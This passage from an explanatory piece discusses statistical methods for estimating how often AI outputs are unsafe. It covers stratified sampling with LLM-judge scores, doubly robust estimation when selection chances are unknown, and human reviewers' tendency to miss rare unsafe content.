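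Tests of the stratified method used ten score groups. On a dataset of multilingual summaries, 300 human labels gave an interval about as narrow as 600 labels would without the judge. However, the guarantee that intervals have the right coverage is only asymptotic, meaning it holds as the samples grow. When the outcome is rare, a few hundred labels can be far too few to rely on that guarantee.

This correction adds little for an analyst who already samples by score. Liu and colleagues calculated the best possible linear correction within ten score groups, using labels that a real analyst wouldn't have, and it reduced the mean squared error by only 1.0 to 5.3%. In the example log, the standard error is 0.23 with the correction and 0.22 with stratified sampling in proportion to band size. The two are close because both methods use the fact that most of the top band is unsafe.

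### Labels with unknown chances of selection

Companies may already have labels from reviewers who read whatever a monitor flagged, but nobody set each output's chance of being selected. Even a properly drawn random sample can give a wrong estimate if reviewers skip some outputs. If they skip a fifth of the unsafe outputs in a simple random sample because the content is disturbing, and label everything else, the estimate for the example log falls from 1% to 0.8%.

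Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, address such gaps with two models. One predicts the human label from the judge's rating and the features of the output and the rater. The other estimates weights that make the labelled outputs, taken together, resemble the full set. The estimator averages the predictions over the full set, then adds the weighted average of the prediction errors on the labelled outputs. It is *doubly robust*, meaning it is accurate if either model is good enough.

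The doubly robust method was tested on real and simulated ratings, while varying how many raters dropped out and how much the labelled data differed from the target. On 300 conversations that people had rated for harmfulness, its 95% intervals contained the true average 86% of the time, compared with 1% for PPI++ and 7% for reweighting alone. On a second dataset, which paired real conversations with simulated "human" ratings from a language model, the doubly robust method reached 93%.

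This is a large improvement, but 86% is still below 95%. The method also assumes that the recorded features capture everything that makes ratings differ between the two sets. It can't correct for labelling only the extremes, because the prediction model would again have to extrapolate to the middle.

### Human mistakes when unsafe outputs are rare

All these methods treat the human label as correct, but people tend to overlook things they rarely see. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this with images of white blood cells. When 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51% of those images. Taking the majority vote of seven students raised the miss rate, because each student was more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell.

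They then ran an experiment with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. In every condition, 20% of the unlabelled images were cancerous. Among the images on which people got feedback, the share was either 20% or 50%. Raising it to 50% reduced misses and increased false alarms. When both shares were 20%, combining nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Asking for probabilities instead, and recalibrating them for each person and again for the group, cut the miss rate to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms.

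That is a good trade for detecting cancer, but it would make an estimate of a 1% rate far too high. If reviewers missed 9% of unsafe outputs in the example log and wrongly flagged 3% of safe ones, the estimated rate would be nearly 4%. Under the best split, they would wrongly flag about 17 outputs in the bottom band, and each would count as 1,541 unsafe outputs.

An expert can easily correct false alarms by reading every output that reviewers call unsafe, since there would be only about 60. Misses are harder to find because they are among the 940 or so outputs that reviewers call safe. Hiding the judge's scores should reduce misses, since a reviewer who knows that an output comes from the bottom band will expect it to be safe. Mixing in some outputs already known to be unsafe would show how many of them the reviewers miss.
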